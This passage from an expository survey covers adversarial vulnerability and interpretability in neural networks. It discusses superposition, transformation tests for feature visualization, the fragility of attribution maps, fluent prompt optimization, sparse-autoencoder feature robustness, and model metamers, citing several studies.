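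### Predicting attacks from the geometry

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the correct answer can be calculated even after an attack. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, then computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

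If E is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to score the original class and the target class, then the best small change under a Euclidean limit is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

When class directions overlap, this change also alters the evidence for classes unrelated to either answer. Attacks found by following the gradient matched the formula closely, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match, and random directions gave 0.

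The match alone is weak evidence about superposition, since the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, with or without overlaps. The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes made the network less robust. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

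Stevinson and colleagues also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attack even if their weights look different. Correlations in the data limit which arrangements a network can learn. To test this, the researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

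| How evidence for different classes occurs | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In pairs of classes that appear together | 33% |
| With the classes on a circle, where neighbours often appear together | 98% |

All these networks solved the same kind of task with over 95 percent accuracy, using the same kind of evidence. Using the same features is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer. The networks must also store those features in similar arrangements.

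### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the change to the picture raised or lowered each class score. They compared this with a prediction based only on the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

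| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

This also happens in networks without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions these networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

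But part of the trend follows from the geometry of small spaces. In two dimensions, an attack that raises the target's score relative to the original's has to move within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, while in ten dimensions it can also move in many directions that the prediction doesn't cover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the width varied. Even networks with enough room for every class were easy to fool, so overlap between class directions can't be the whole explanation, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

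Nobody has a list of the true features in earlier layers, so researchers estimate them with the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that were adversarially trained at four strengths, including zero. When limited to the same number of features per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reason that greater superposition gives an autoencoder more features to reconstruct and more interference to untangle, so a smaller error suggests less superposition.

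Shi and colleagues couldn't think of a change to the network, besides a change in how much its features overlap, that would reduce the reconstruction error. But adversarial training might make the network's activity less varied, and therefore easier to reconstruct, without changing how much any two features overlap. They also note that other influences on this measure remain untested.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active in the ordinary network. In its last stage, an unaltered photograph activated about 126 features and a strong attack about 351, or 2.8 times as many. A one-step attack activated only 2 percent more than a photograph. One would expect the large increase if strong attacks combine many weakly active features, but a perturbation made of fragile patterns that really predict the target class could also activate many features.

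Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Their ResNet18 experiments vary only robustness, so they can't show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They measured each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activity and calculated the number of *effective features*:

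F = exp(−sum of p · ln p)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them has 70 percent of the activity and the others have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Within a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers but rose by up to four times in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to drop some.

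These findings contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against interference as a cause, because F doesn't measure which features overlap or whether an attacker can activate them together. For example, Gorton and Lewis's robust toy models often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, probably because some arrangements of features are safer than others. Autoencoders can also split one feature into several, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons. Their ResNet-18 result may not conflict with that of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish ImageNet's many classes and may have had less spare capacity.

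### Fragile data or crowded storage?

Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a pattern is equally fragile for every network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness also depends on how a network stores its features. A feature may be easy to exploit in a network where it overlaps with the directions that matter for a decision, but safe in one that stores it at right angles to them.

| Situation | If attacks use fragile patterns in the data | If attacks use interference |
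|---|---|---|
| Two networks use the same features but arrange them differently | attacks should transfer | attacks may fail to transfer |
| A network gets more room for the same features | it should stay vulnerable | it should become less vulnerable |
| A new network trains on the perturbations alone | it should learn to classify photographs | it should do so only if overlapping features are also related in the data |

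The last row is the hardest for the interference account to explain, because networks trained on relabelled perturbations did learn to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This isn't enough by itself, because if a perturbation towards "deer" consisted of features that overlapped with "deer" only by chance in one network, a new network would learn the wrong associations.

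The explanation works better if related features tend to overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that when a toy model lacked room to keep correlated features at right angles, it placed them close together. In Stevinson's image classifiers, "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. A perturbation that exploits the overlaps with "deer" might then contain many features that deer really have. This could account for some of the relabelling result. To find out how much, one could repeat the relabelling with toy models whose features are either correlated or independent.

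Interference seems to better explain Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network but not others trained the same way. They could exploit overlaps that depend on a network's random starting point, like those in the toy networks whose attacks rarely transferred.

Both accounts can also be true of the same perturbation. In the worked example, e of the 11e change comes from the target's own evidence and 10e comes from interference. If the target is itself a fragile pattern that predicts the label, an attacker benefits from both the pattern and the interference. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this is in ordinary deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it.

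### What would the transformation test remove?

If interference is a major cause, the static in a feature visualization may consist of many features the network really uses, each weakly active, in a combination that photographs rarely contain. The invented heron unit had a separate term for speckle that never mattered in photographs. Interference could produce the same response without such a term if the speckle slightly activated a hundred detectors for other things.

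It is then difficult to divide patterns into real features and artifacts, because every component is a real feature of something and only the combination is unnatural. Even the combination isn't completely foreign to natural inputs, since interference alone pushes about 2 percent of them past the threshold in the example above.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss a similar problem with the connections between features. Superposition creates connections that really exist in the network but don't improve its performance and may harm it. The researchers would like to leave these connections out when studying what a network has learned, but include them when studying adversarial examples. They present these ideas in an informal note, with low confidence. In their more realistic toy model, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so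 discarding the small ones would not separate the two kinds.

The transformation test doesn't separate them either, because it measures only the total response. Take the target with a threshold of 0.3 again, and suppose that every random shift leaves the target's own evidence intact but halves the activity of the other 100 features:

| Increase in each feature | Response before the shift | Response after the shift |
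|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The weaker pattern fails the test completely, but the stronger one passes even though five sixths of the signal that reaches the threshold after the shift still comes from interference. An optimizer with no size limit can use the stronger pattern, and it can also favour features that tolerate shifts well.

The test therefore selects combinations whose total effect survives, and these may include large, recognizable features that have little to do with the target. The traffic light that made a network classify a bee as a fly may be an example, although the network may instead have learned to associate coloured circles with flies. The test can also remove a fine-grained feature that the network uses, like the camera grid.

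The autoencoder counts suggest a way to check how much interference the test removes. A researcher could make visualizations of the same unit with and without random transformations, adjust them to produce equal responses, and count the active features in each. If the transformations mainly remove interference, the visualization made with them should have fewer active features, closer to the number in photographs that excite the unit equally strongly. The researcher could then switch off the active features one at a time, in that visualization and in the photographs, to see whether the same ones produce the response.

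## Does the test work for heatmaps and language models?

Adversarial patterns can also appear in explanations of ordinary photographs. An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores how much each part of one input mattered to one output. Some methods find the map by optimization, which can introduce an adversarial pattern even when it starts from a photograph.

### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

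Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal stops a classifier from recognizing the object. A mask gives every pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete). The method replaces deleted pixels with a uniform colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the photograph. The optimizer minimizes

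λ · (total amount deleted) + score of the class for the masked photograph

In one example, the mask added sharp artifacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Both masks made the network miss the object, but neither showed which parts of the image the network had relied on.

Masks can do this because they allow values between 0 and 1. If the replacement colour is 0.5 and a pixel has the value 0.9, a mask value of 0.99 moves the pixel to 0.896, a change of about one step in an ordinary image file. Suppose that every pixel in a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels differs from the replacement colour by 0.4, and that the score's gradient at each pixel has size 0.01. Applying the same mask value to the half of the pixels where it lowers the score reduces the score by about 1. This deletes only half a percent of the picture in total, whereas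 deleting a real object might take a fifth of it, so the penalty on the amount deleted favours the adversarial solution.

Fong and Vedaldi changed the objective to

λ₁ · (total amount deleted) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) + average over small random shifts of the class score

They also optimized a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold. As in feature visualization, the remedy combines a transformation test with a prior. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the shifts, the roughness penalty and the coarse mask as ways to prevent adversarial solutions.

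The shifts were at most 3 pixels. The finest stripes that the coarse mask can contain repeat every 16 pixels, and for the linear unit described earlier, averaging over such small shifts leaves 91 percent of their amplitude. Most of the protection against artifacts therefore probably comes from the mask's smoothness. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) relies on smoothness even more, by fixing the mask's area and choosing only among smooth masks.

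Fong and Vedaldi then tested whether the masks had found the right regions. They blurred the masks and turned them into plain shapes to remove any fine structure, then used the shapes to edit 5,000 photographs. The class probability fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with a uniform colour, noise or blur, although they had optimized their standard masks with blur alone. In a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar. Editing the picture by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, probably because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

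### Unstable maps: the method or the network?

Most attribution methods calculate a map directly from gradients or internal activity, without searching for a mask. Researchers have often tested these methods by changing the input slightly and checking whether the map stays the same. If the map changes, either the method or the network may be at fault. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes both as reasons why attribution methods fail.

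In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues constructed a case in which any error must come from the saliency method. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights and always give the same answer for the same picture.

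Plain gradient maps were identical for both networks. But a common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, so a pixel with a gradient of 2 scores 1 in the first network, where its value is 0.5, and −1 in the second, where its value is −0.5. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture to the input, and its maps changed with some reference pictures but not others. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the input by a pattern of checkered boxes instead of a constant, the boxes appeared in many of the maps. Averaging the maps over random noise didn't help, because it doesn't remove the underlying method's error.

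Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that heatmaps were unstable and attributed this to the network. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in 512 photographs by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network's answers stayed the same, but for all three heatmap methods they tested, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes chosen by an optimizer altered the heatmaps more, and one moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

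Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map can be correct both before and after such a change, because the network really is sensitive to different pixels at the two inputs. If δ is the change to the input, the gradient changes by about

H · δ

where H contains the rates at which the gradient itself changes. In a linear network H is zero, so the map never changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a similar result for a single layer and recommends changing how researchers train networks rather than designing new explanation methods. However, the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so comparing individual pixels may exaggerate the problem.

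The network and the attribution method often both contribute to a change in a heatmap. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, split the change into a part due to the network's response and a part due to how the method weights gradients along its path. Adjusting their method lowers the upper bound they prove for the weighting part, but not the bound for the network's part.

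*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared heatmaps before and after further training, using 2,430 chest X-rays that three networks classified correctly at both stages. With one heatmap method, the highlighted areas overlapped more for InceptionV3 than for DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699, where 1 is perfect overlap). With another method, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). A researcher who used only one method would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which network was more stable.

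Even perfect stability doesn't make a heatmap faithful. One that always highlights the centre of the picture never changes, but explains nothing. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and found that attention rollout, a method for transformers, gave consistently stable maps that located objects poorly. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, criticize an earlier definition of "faithful" attention because it seems to require only stability.

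A faithful heatmap may also have to change when the input changes slightly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) objects that a standard measure of stability assumes the network treats similar inputs alike. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, because a tiny change to the input can change the network's prediction.

It seems better to check the map against the network's behaviour. One way is to measure its *infidelity*, which is the average squared error when the map is used to predict how the output changes as the input changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that smoothing a map makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity. But infidelity tests only predictions about the output, and a network can often produce the same output in more than one way.

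### The same answer by another route

*Insertion* is a widely used output test. It keeps the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, replaces the others with a uniform colour and records the probability the network gives to its original answer. The insertion score is this probability averaged over different numbers of kept pixels. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized this score directly to find out what kind of heatmap scores highest.

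Their optimizer looks for five masks, which replace 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the picture. Each mask α minimizes

−(class score for α · photograph + (1 − α) · background) + β · |area kept − area required|

Each smaller mask must lie inside the next larger one, and the attribution map is the average of all five. In the main experiments, the background changed to a new random colour at every step, so the masks had to work with many backgrounds. This resembles a transformation test, although it involves no shifts or rotations.

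The maps scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, while the best established methods in the comparison scored 0.487 and 0.566. But the maps consisted of scattered specks. In a sample of 100, the largest connected piece contained on average only 2.4 percent of the selected pixels.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the masked pictures produced the answer in the same way as the original photograph:

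1. Run the original photograph through the network, and switch off the channel in the last block of features whose removal lowers the probability of the answer most.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Keep these channels switched off and repeat the insertion test.

The measure is the ratio

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

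If ρ is close to 1, the network's answer on the masked pictures hardly depends on the channels that supported its original answer. Across 3,000 photographs, ρ averaged 0.793 for the optimized maps on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. For most other methods it was between 0.36 and 0.46. When Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of random channels in VGG16, ρ was about 0.995 for every method, so the result depends on which channels are off. The optimized maps also stood out at each of three layers and with three different stopping points.

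The invented heron unit shows why we can't tell the difference from the output alone. Its response is the sum of the amount of grey neck (N) and the amount of camera grid (G), plus K − 5 when the amount of speckle (K) exceeds 5. Suppose a photograph has N = 6 and G = 1, and nothing else in it affects the response.

| What the map keeps | Response | Response with the neck and grid detectors off |
|---|---|---|
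| The whole photograph | 7 | 0 |
| The neck | 6 | 0 |
| Scattered pixels that form speckle, with K = 11 | 6 | 6 |

The last two maps score equally on an output test. The internal check separates them because only the neck map relies on what produced the original response. A map that highlighted the camera grid would also pass the internal check, since the grid contributed to that response too. Unlike human recognition, this check doesn't favour patterns that people can see.

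In another test, Zhang and McMillan replaced the photograph with an all-black picture and ran the optimizer once for every class except the one the network already assigned to that picture. Without further restrictions, the network assigned the result to the requested class in 92.8 to 100 percent of cases across six networks. The replacement colour wasn't black, so the mask could draw a pattern in two colours, which in effect made it a feature visualization.

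### Filtering the gradient

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, compares every internal value in the chosen layers with its value for the original photograph. If the next step would raise a value that is already too high, or lower one that is already too low, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive for the original photograph. Neither version changes the weights or how the network processes a picture.

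The table also includes Grad-CAM, an established method that combines a late layer's activity with gradients.

| | Unrestricted | Strict filter | Looser filter | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, VGG16 | 0.729 | 0.512 | 0.566 | 0.453 |
| Insertion score, ResNet50 | 0.849 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.563 |
| ρ, VGG16 | 0.793 | 0.360 | 0.423 | 0.388 |
| ρ, ResNet50 | 0.822 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.433 |
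| Requested class from a black picture, VGG16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Requested class from a black picture, ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |

The filter greatly reduces the reliance on other routes, and the maps still score higher than Grad-CAM's. Part of the unrestricted optimizer's advantage in the insertion test therefore came from effects that have little to do with the original answer. In this case, averaging over random changes to the background colour was not enough to prevent this.

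One variant of the filter shows that a single internal check can also miss the problem. On VGG16 its ρ was 0.424, close to established methods, but it still produced the requested class from a black picture 95.2 percent of the time. It failed the same way on AlexNet.

Smooth masks seem to avoid the problem without a filter. The extremal perturbation method had a ρ of 0.368 on VGG16 and 0.408 on ResNet50. This supports the idea that smoothness, more than small shifts, protects optimized masks from adversarial solutions. However, a smooth mask can't pick out finely scattered evidence, even if the network uses it.

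The measure ρ is limited because switching off channels can put the network into an unnatural state and because, with superposition, one channel may serve several features. Zhang and McMillan set no value of ρ above which a map counts as unfaithful, so they use it only to rank methods. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, they hid patches of the picture instead of switching off channels. The unrestricted maps had a ratio of 0.453 and the filtered ones 0.397, while two established methods had 0.467 and 0.462. The ratio hardly separated good maps from bad ones, but the black-picture test still did, with 99.5 percent against 0.1 percent.

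### Fluent prompts

Small shifts and rotations have no direct counterpart in text. Language models read text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have instead required optimized text to be fluent, or replaced words with synonyms.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted feature visualization to text. For a prompt t, their method maximizes

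f(t) − λ · (average improbability of each token)

where f is the response of the chosen unit. The improbability is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. This has the same form as the frequency penalty for images, with fluency in place of smoothness. It is a prior rather than a transformation test, because a fluent prompt could still lose its effect when a single word changes.

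Text can't change in small steps, so the method uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens. It tries many of them and keeps the best prompts for eight strengths of the penalty. Thompson and colleagues applied it to 12-token prompts in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary text of this length has an average improbability of 3.7 per token, and they counted anything below 6 as reasonably natural.

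One experiment compared optimized prompts with the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. The optimized prompts produced stronger responses when there was no limit on how improbable they could be. With a limit of 6, the real passages produced slightly stronger responses. For these directions, optimized prompts therefore beat real text only when they were allowed to be unnatural.

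The result was different for one neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Even at an improbability of 4, optimized prompts raised its response by 1 to 1.5 units more than the strongest passages in 500 million tokens of text, often by combining several such phrases in a way that real text rarely does. Optimization also revealed that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish word "ejemplo". These findings are useful because they suggest that the neuron detects more than one exact spelling.

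But the optimized prompts would give a misleading picture of how the neuron usually behaves. The best prompts produced responses of about 10. Responses above 5 come mainly from example phrases, while many other kinds of text produce weaker responses. The search was also unreliable. Over 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest response varied from 2.4 to 10.2.

### Do features survive a change of one word?

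In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models survive small changes to the text. They used short texts from four datasets and autoencoders for the models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text, then recorded the most active autoencoder features at the end.

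They replaced a single token, using either the most disruptive replacement found by an optimizer or synonyms suggested by another language model. They averaged the synonym results over 50 versions of each text. The table gives results for Gemma2-9B with a set of about 131,000 features.

| Replacement for one token | Most active features that remain | Selected features switched off |
|---|---|---|
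| A synonym | 68.7% | 0% |
| Chosen by an optimizer | roughly 20–30% | about 90% |

As with images, a feature that survives typical changes may not survive the worst one. The individually selected features all survived synonym substitution, but an optimizer could switch off most of them by changing one token. Across the three models, between 66.2 and 73.4 percent of the most active features survived a synonym substitution. In both Gemma models, features from the larger set survived slightly less often than those from the smaller one.

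Li and colleagues also tested whether the attacks disrupted the autoencoder or the language model. They trained simple classifiers to detect one broad property in the language model's activity, such as whether a request was harmful or a sentence positive. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks disrupt the autoencoder's features without substantially changing the model's own activity.

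This control is weaker than the one in the digit experiment, where the two networks were identical by construction. A classifier that detects harmful requests could keep working even if most of the model's other activity changed. Comparing the change in the model's activity with the change in the autoencoder's features would separate the two explanations better. The texts were also short, typically 5 to 30 tokens, so one new token could change much of what a text is about.

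A real feature can disappear when a synonym replaces a word. For example, a feature that detects the word "big" should switch off when "large" replaces it, and a language model may well need such a feature to choose the next word. That feature would fail the synonym test, much as the camera grid fails the random-shift test. Conversely, a feature that is always active would pass every synonym test without representing anything in particular.

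It therefore helps to check whether a feature also responds to changes that should affect it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for two image networks. They matched autoencoder features with human-labelled concepts, then altered specific attributes and checked whether the matching features responded accordingly. Larger sets of features sometimes did worse on this test too, so adding features doesn't guarantee that each one becomes easier to interpret.

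A closer counterpart of the transformation test would be to optimize a prompt for a unit's average response over many paraphrases, as Athalye et al. averaged over viewpoints. Neither Thompson et al. nor Li et al. tried this. A researcher could then apply Zhang and McMillan's internal check to the resulting prompts by finding the parts of the model that make the unit respond to ordinary text, switching them off, and seeing whether the prompts still activate the unit.

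## Which transformations should count, and whose perception decides?

A feature that detects the word "big" fails a synonym test because the test replaces that word. Image features can fail for the same reason. Someone has to choose the transformations and their range, and a different choice can change whether a pattern counts as a real feature, even though the network stays the same.

### One edge detector, several verdicts

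Suppose that a unit detects edges at one angle, and that its response falls along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees as the edge turns away from that angle:

response = exp(−θ² / 200)

Here θ is the difference in degrees. An edge at the preferred angle gives 1, an edge 10 degrees off gives 0.61, and an edge 30 degrees off gives 0.01. The table shows the average response to the preferred edge under random rotation in either direction.

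| Largest rotation | Average response that remains |
|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 96% |
| 10 degrees | 86% |
| 22.5 degrees | 54% |
| 45 degrees | 28% |
| 90 degrees | 14% |

The edge easily passes with the 5 degrees of rotation used in the 2017 visualization recipe. It barely keeps half its effect with the 22.5 degrees that Athalye and colleagues used for flat pictures, and it fails with 90 degrees. Yet the edge is the unit's real feature in all three cases.

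With the widest range, an optimizer would also produce the wrong image. Concentric rings contain edges at every angle and look the same after any rotation about their centre. If they excite the unit at 30 percent of its maximum, they score twice as high as the edge, and a researcher might conclude that the unit detects circles.

If the range of transformations is too narrow, a lot of static could survive it. A rotation of 1 degree, for example, moves everything within 57 pixels of the centre by less than a pixel.

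### Where could the transformations come from?

Most researchers choose transformations that make little difference to people, such as slightly tilting a picture of a cat. But which changes people can ignore depends on the task, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that no simple rule can capture human judgment here. If a distance measure always placed two pictures with the same human label closer together than two with different labels, we could classify any picture perfectly by taking one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task.

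A second option is to use the transformations the network was trained with, such as random flips and crops. The transformed images then at least resemble inputs the network has learned to handle. But the network has also learned to ignore these changes, so many kinds of patterns will survive them, as Crawford and colleagues warned about their own test.

The third option is to measure what the unit itself ignores. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, optimized several images at once to maximize

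sum of the unit's responses + α · (how natural the images are) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images)

They measured distance by the activity in the preceding layer and chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90 percent of the maximum. The resulting images differ as much as possible while still exciting the unit strongly. Using the smallest distance between images matters because maximizing the average distance could put half the images at one extreme and half at the other, with none in between.

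Units in VGG-19, an image classifier, differ in which transformations they tolerate. One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, wherever the lines fell and whatever their angle, so random shifts suit it. Another responded only to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, so random shifts don't suit it, although it tolerated changes in the shape's size and colour.

Cadena and colleagues confirmed this by optimizing a larger image so that the average response across all possible crops was high, in effect a very broad shift test. Texture units such as the grid detector still responded strongly, but the response of shape units dropped substantially. One shape unit responded to a circular pattern in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but its large image showed only a field of slanted edges. The test hid a real unit's feature, just as wide rotations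 do in the invented example. Visualizing a whole channel instead of one neuron carries a similar risk, because the image has to excite the neuron at every position.

The right transformations also depend on the network. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues found almost no units that responded the same way wherever a texture's lines fell, even though the network was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and was about as accurate.

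Measured invariances describe a unit well, but they can't test whether its features are real. If we count only transformations that leave the unit's response high, every pattern passes, including artifacts. We have to choose the transformations some other way, and the obvious candidates are those that people can ignore. How well this works depends on how closely networks' invariances match people's.

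### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this agreement directly. *Metamers* are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same, as when two mixtures of light look like the same colour. To make metamers for a network, they proceeded as follows:

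1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
3. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than for two random photographs and the network gives both inputs the same label.

Every later stage then responds nearly the same way. People saw the results briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

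People easily recognized metamers from early stages, which still looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers in the main experiments. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

Four other networks were trained without labels to produce similar activity for different views of the same picture, such as two crops. The metamers from their late layers were just as hard to recognize. Training a network to ignore changes that people also ignore therefore doesn't stop it from ignoring many changes that people notice.

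Adversarial training made metamers from late layers more recognizable, though still much less so than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Penalizing roughness while making the metamers helped a little, but less than adversarial training. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (rank correlation 0.31). Something about adversarial training apparently brings a network's invariances closer to people's, but Feather and colleagues doubt that the cause is robustness itself.

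Other networks usually couldn't recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers either, and people's success at recognizing a set of metamers correlated closely with other networks' success. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. People may have such peculiarities too, but making human metamers in the same way would require detailed access to the brain. *MAME* describes a way to search for them using feedback from human observers instead.

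### Ignoring what people see

A network's output can also stay the same when the object people see changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. For each photograph it produces 1,000 class scores and many other values that it doesn't use for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused values from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard ResNet18, and a similar attack using gradients worked on an ordinary ResNet152.

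They argue that this happens because ordinary training rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, not for using all of it. To test this, they added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, whose position gave away the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on these pictures. When the researchers removed the pixel, it got 73.8 percent wrong, although the digits were as clear as before. The reversible network got 57.1 percent wrong. Its error rate fell to 34.7 percent when the researchers changed the training to penalize the network if a second classifier could read the digit from the unused values.

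This experiment is a serious problem for the transformation test. A random shift would move the pixel to a position that stands for another digit or none, so the test would probably reject the pattern the network relies on most. The digit's shape would survive the shift and seem a more sensible explanation to people, but the network largely ignores it.

Adversarial training can make a network ignore even more, because it trains the network to disregard every change within a limit. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes small enough to fall within that limit but still alter what people see. Pixel values in their digit images run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A limit of 0.4 lets someone fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which is often enough to turn one digit into another.

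They made such changes automatically and by hand, and counted a change as successful only if more than 70 percent of the people who labelled the picture agreed on the same new digit.

| Limit on each pixel value | Automatic changes that succeeded | Handmade changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 percent of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. The guarantee held on the altered digits, but the changes had made a different answer correct. The network agreed with people on 60 percent of the digits altered automatically and 12 percent of those altered by hand, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing.

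Jacobsen (2019) likewise reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small changes are more open to this kind of error than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues found some extra vulnerability even in networks trained with limits below 0.1. Too wide a limit affects a network much as too wide a rotation affects the edge detector test. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem only on handwritten digits, because in 2020 no network could withstand such large changes to photographs.

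### Do adversarial patterns mean anything to people?

So far, people have been the standard for what a network should notice. But people might also respond to adversarial patterns to some extent. If so, these patterns would not be visible only to machines.

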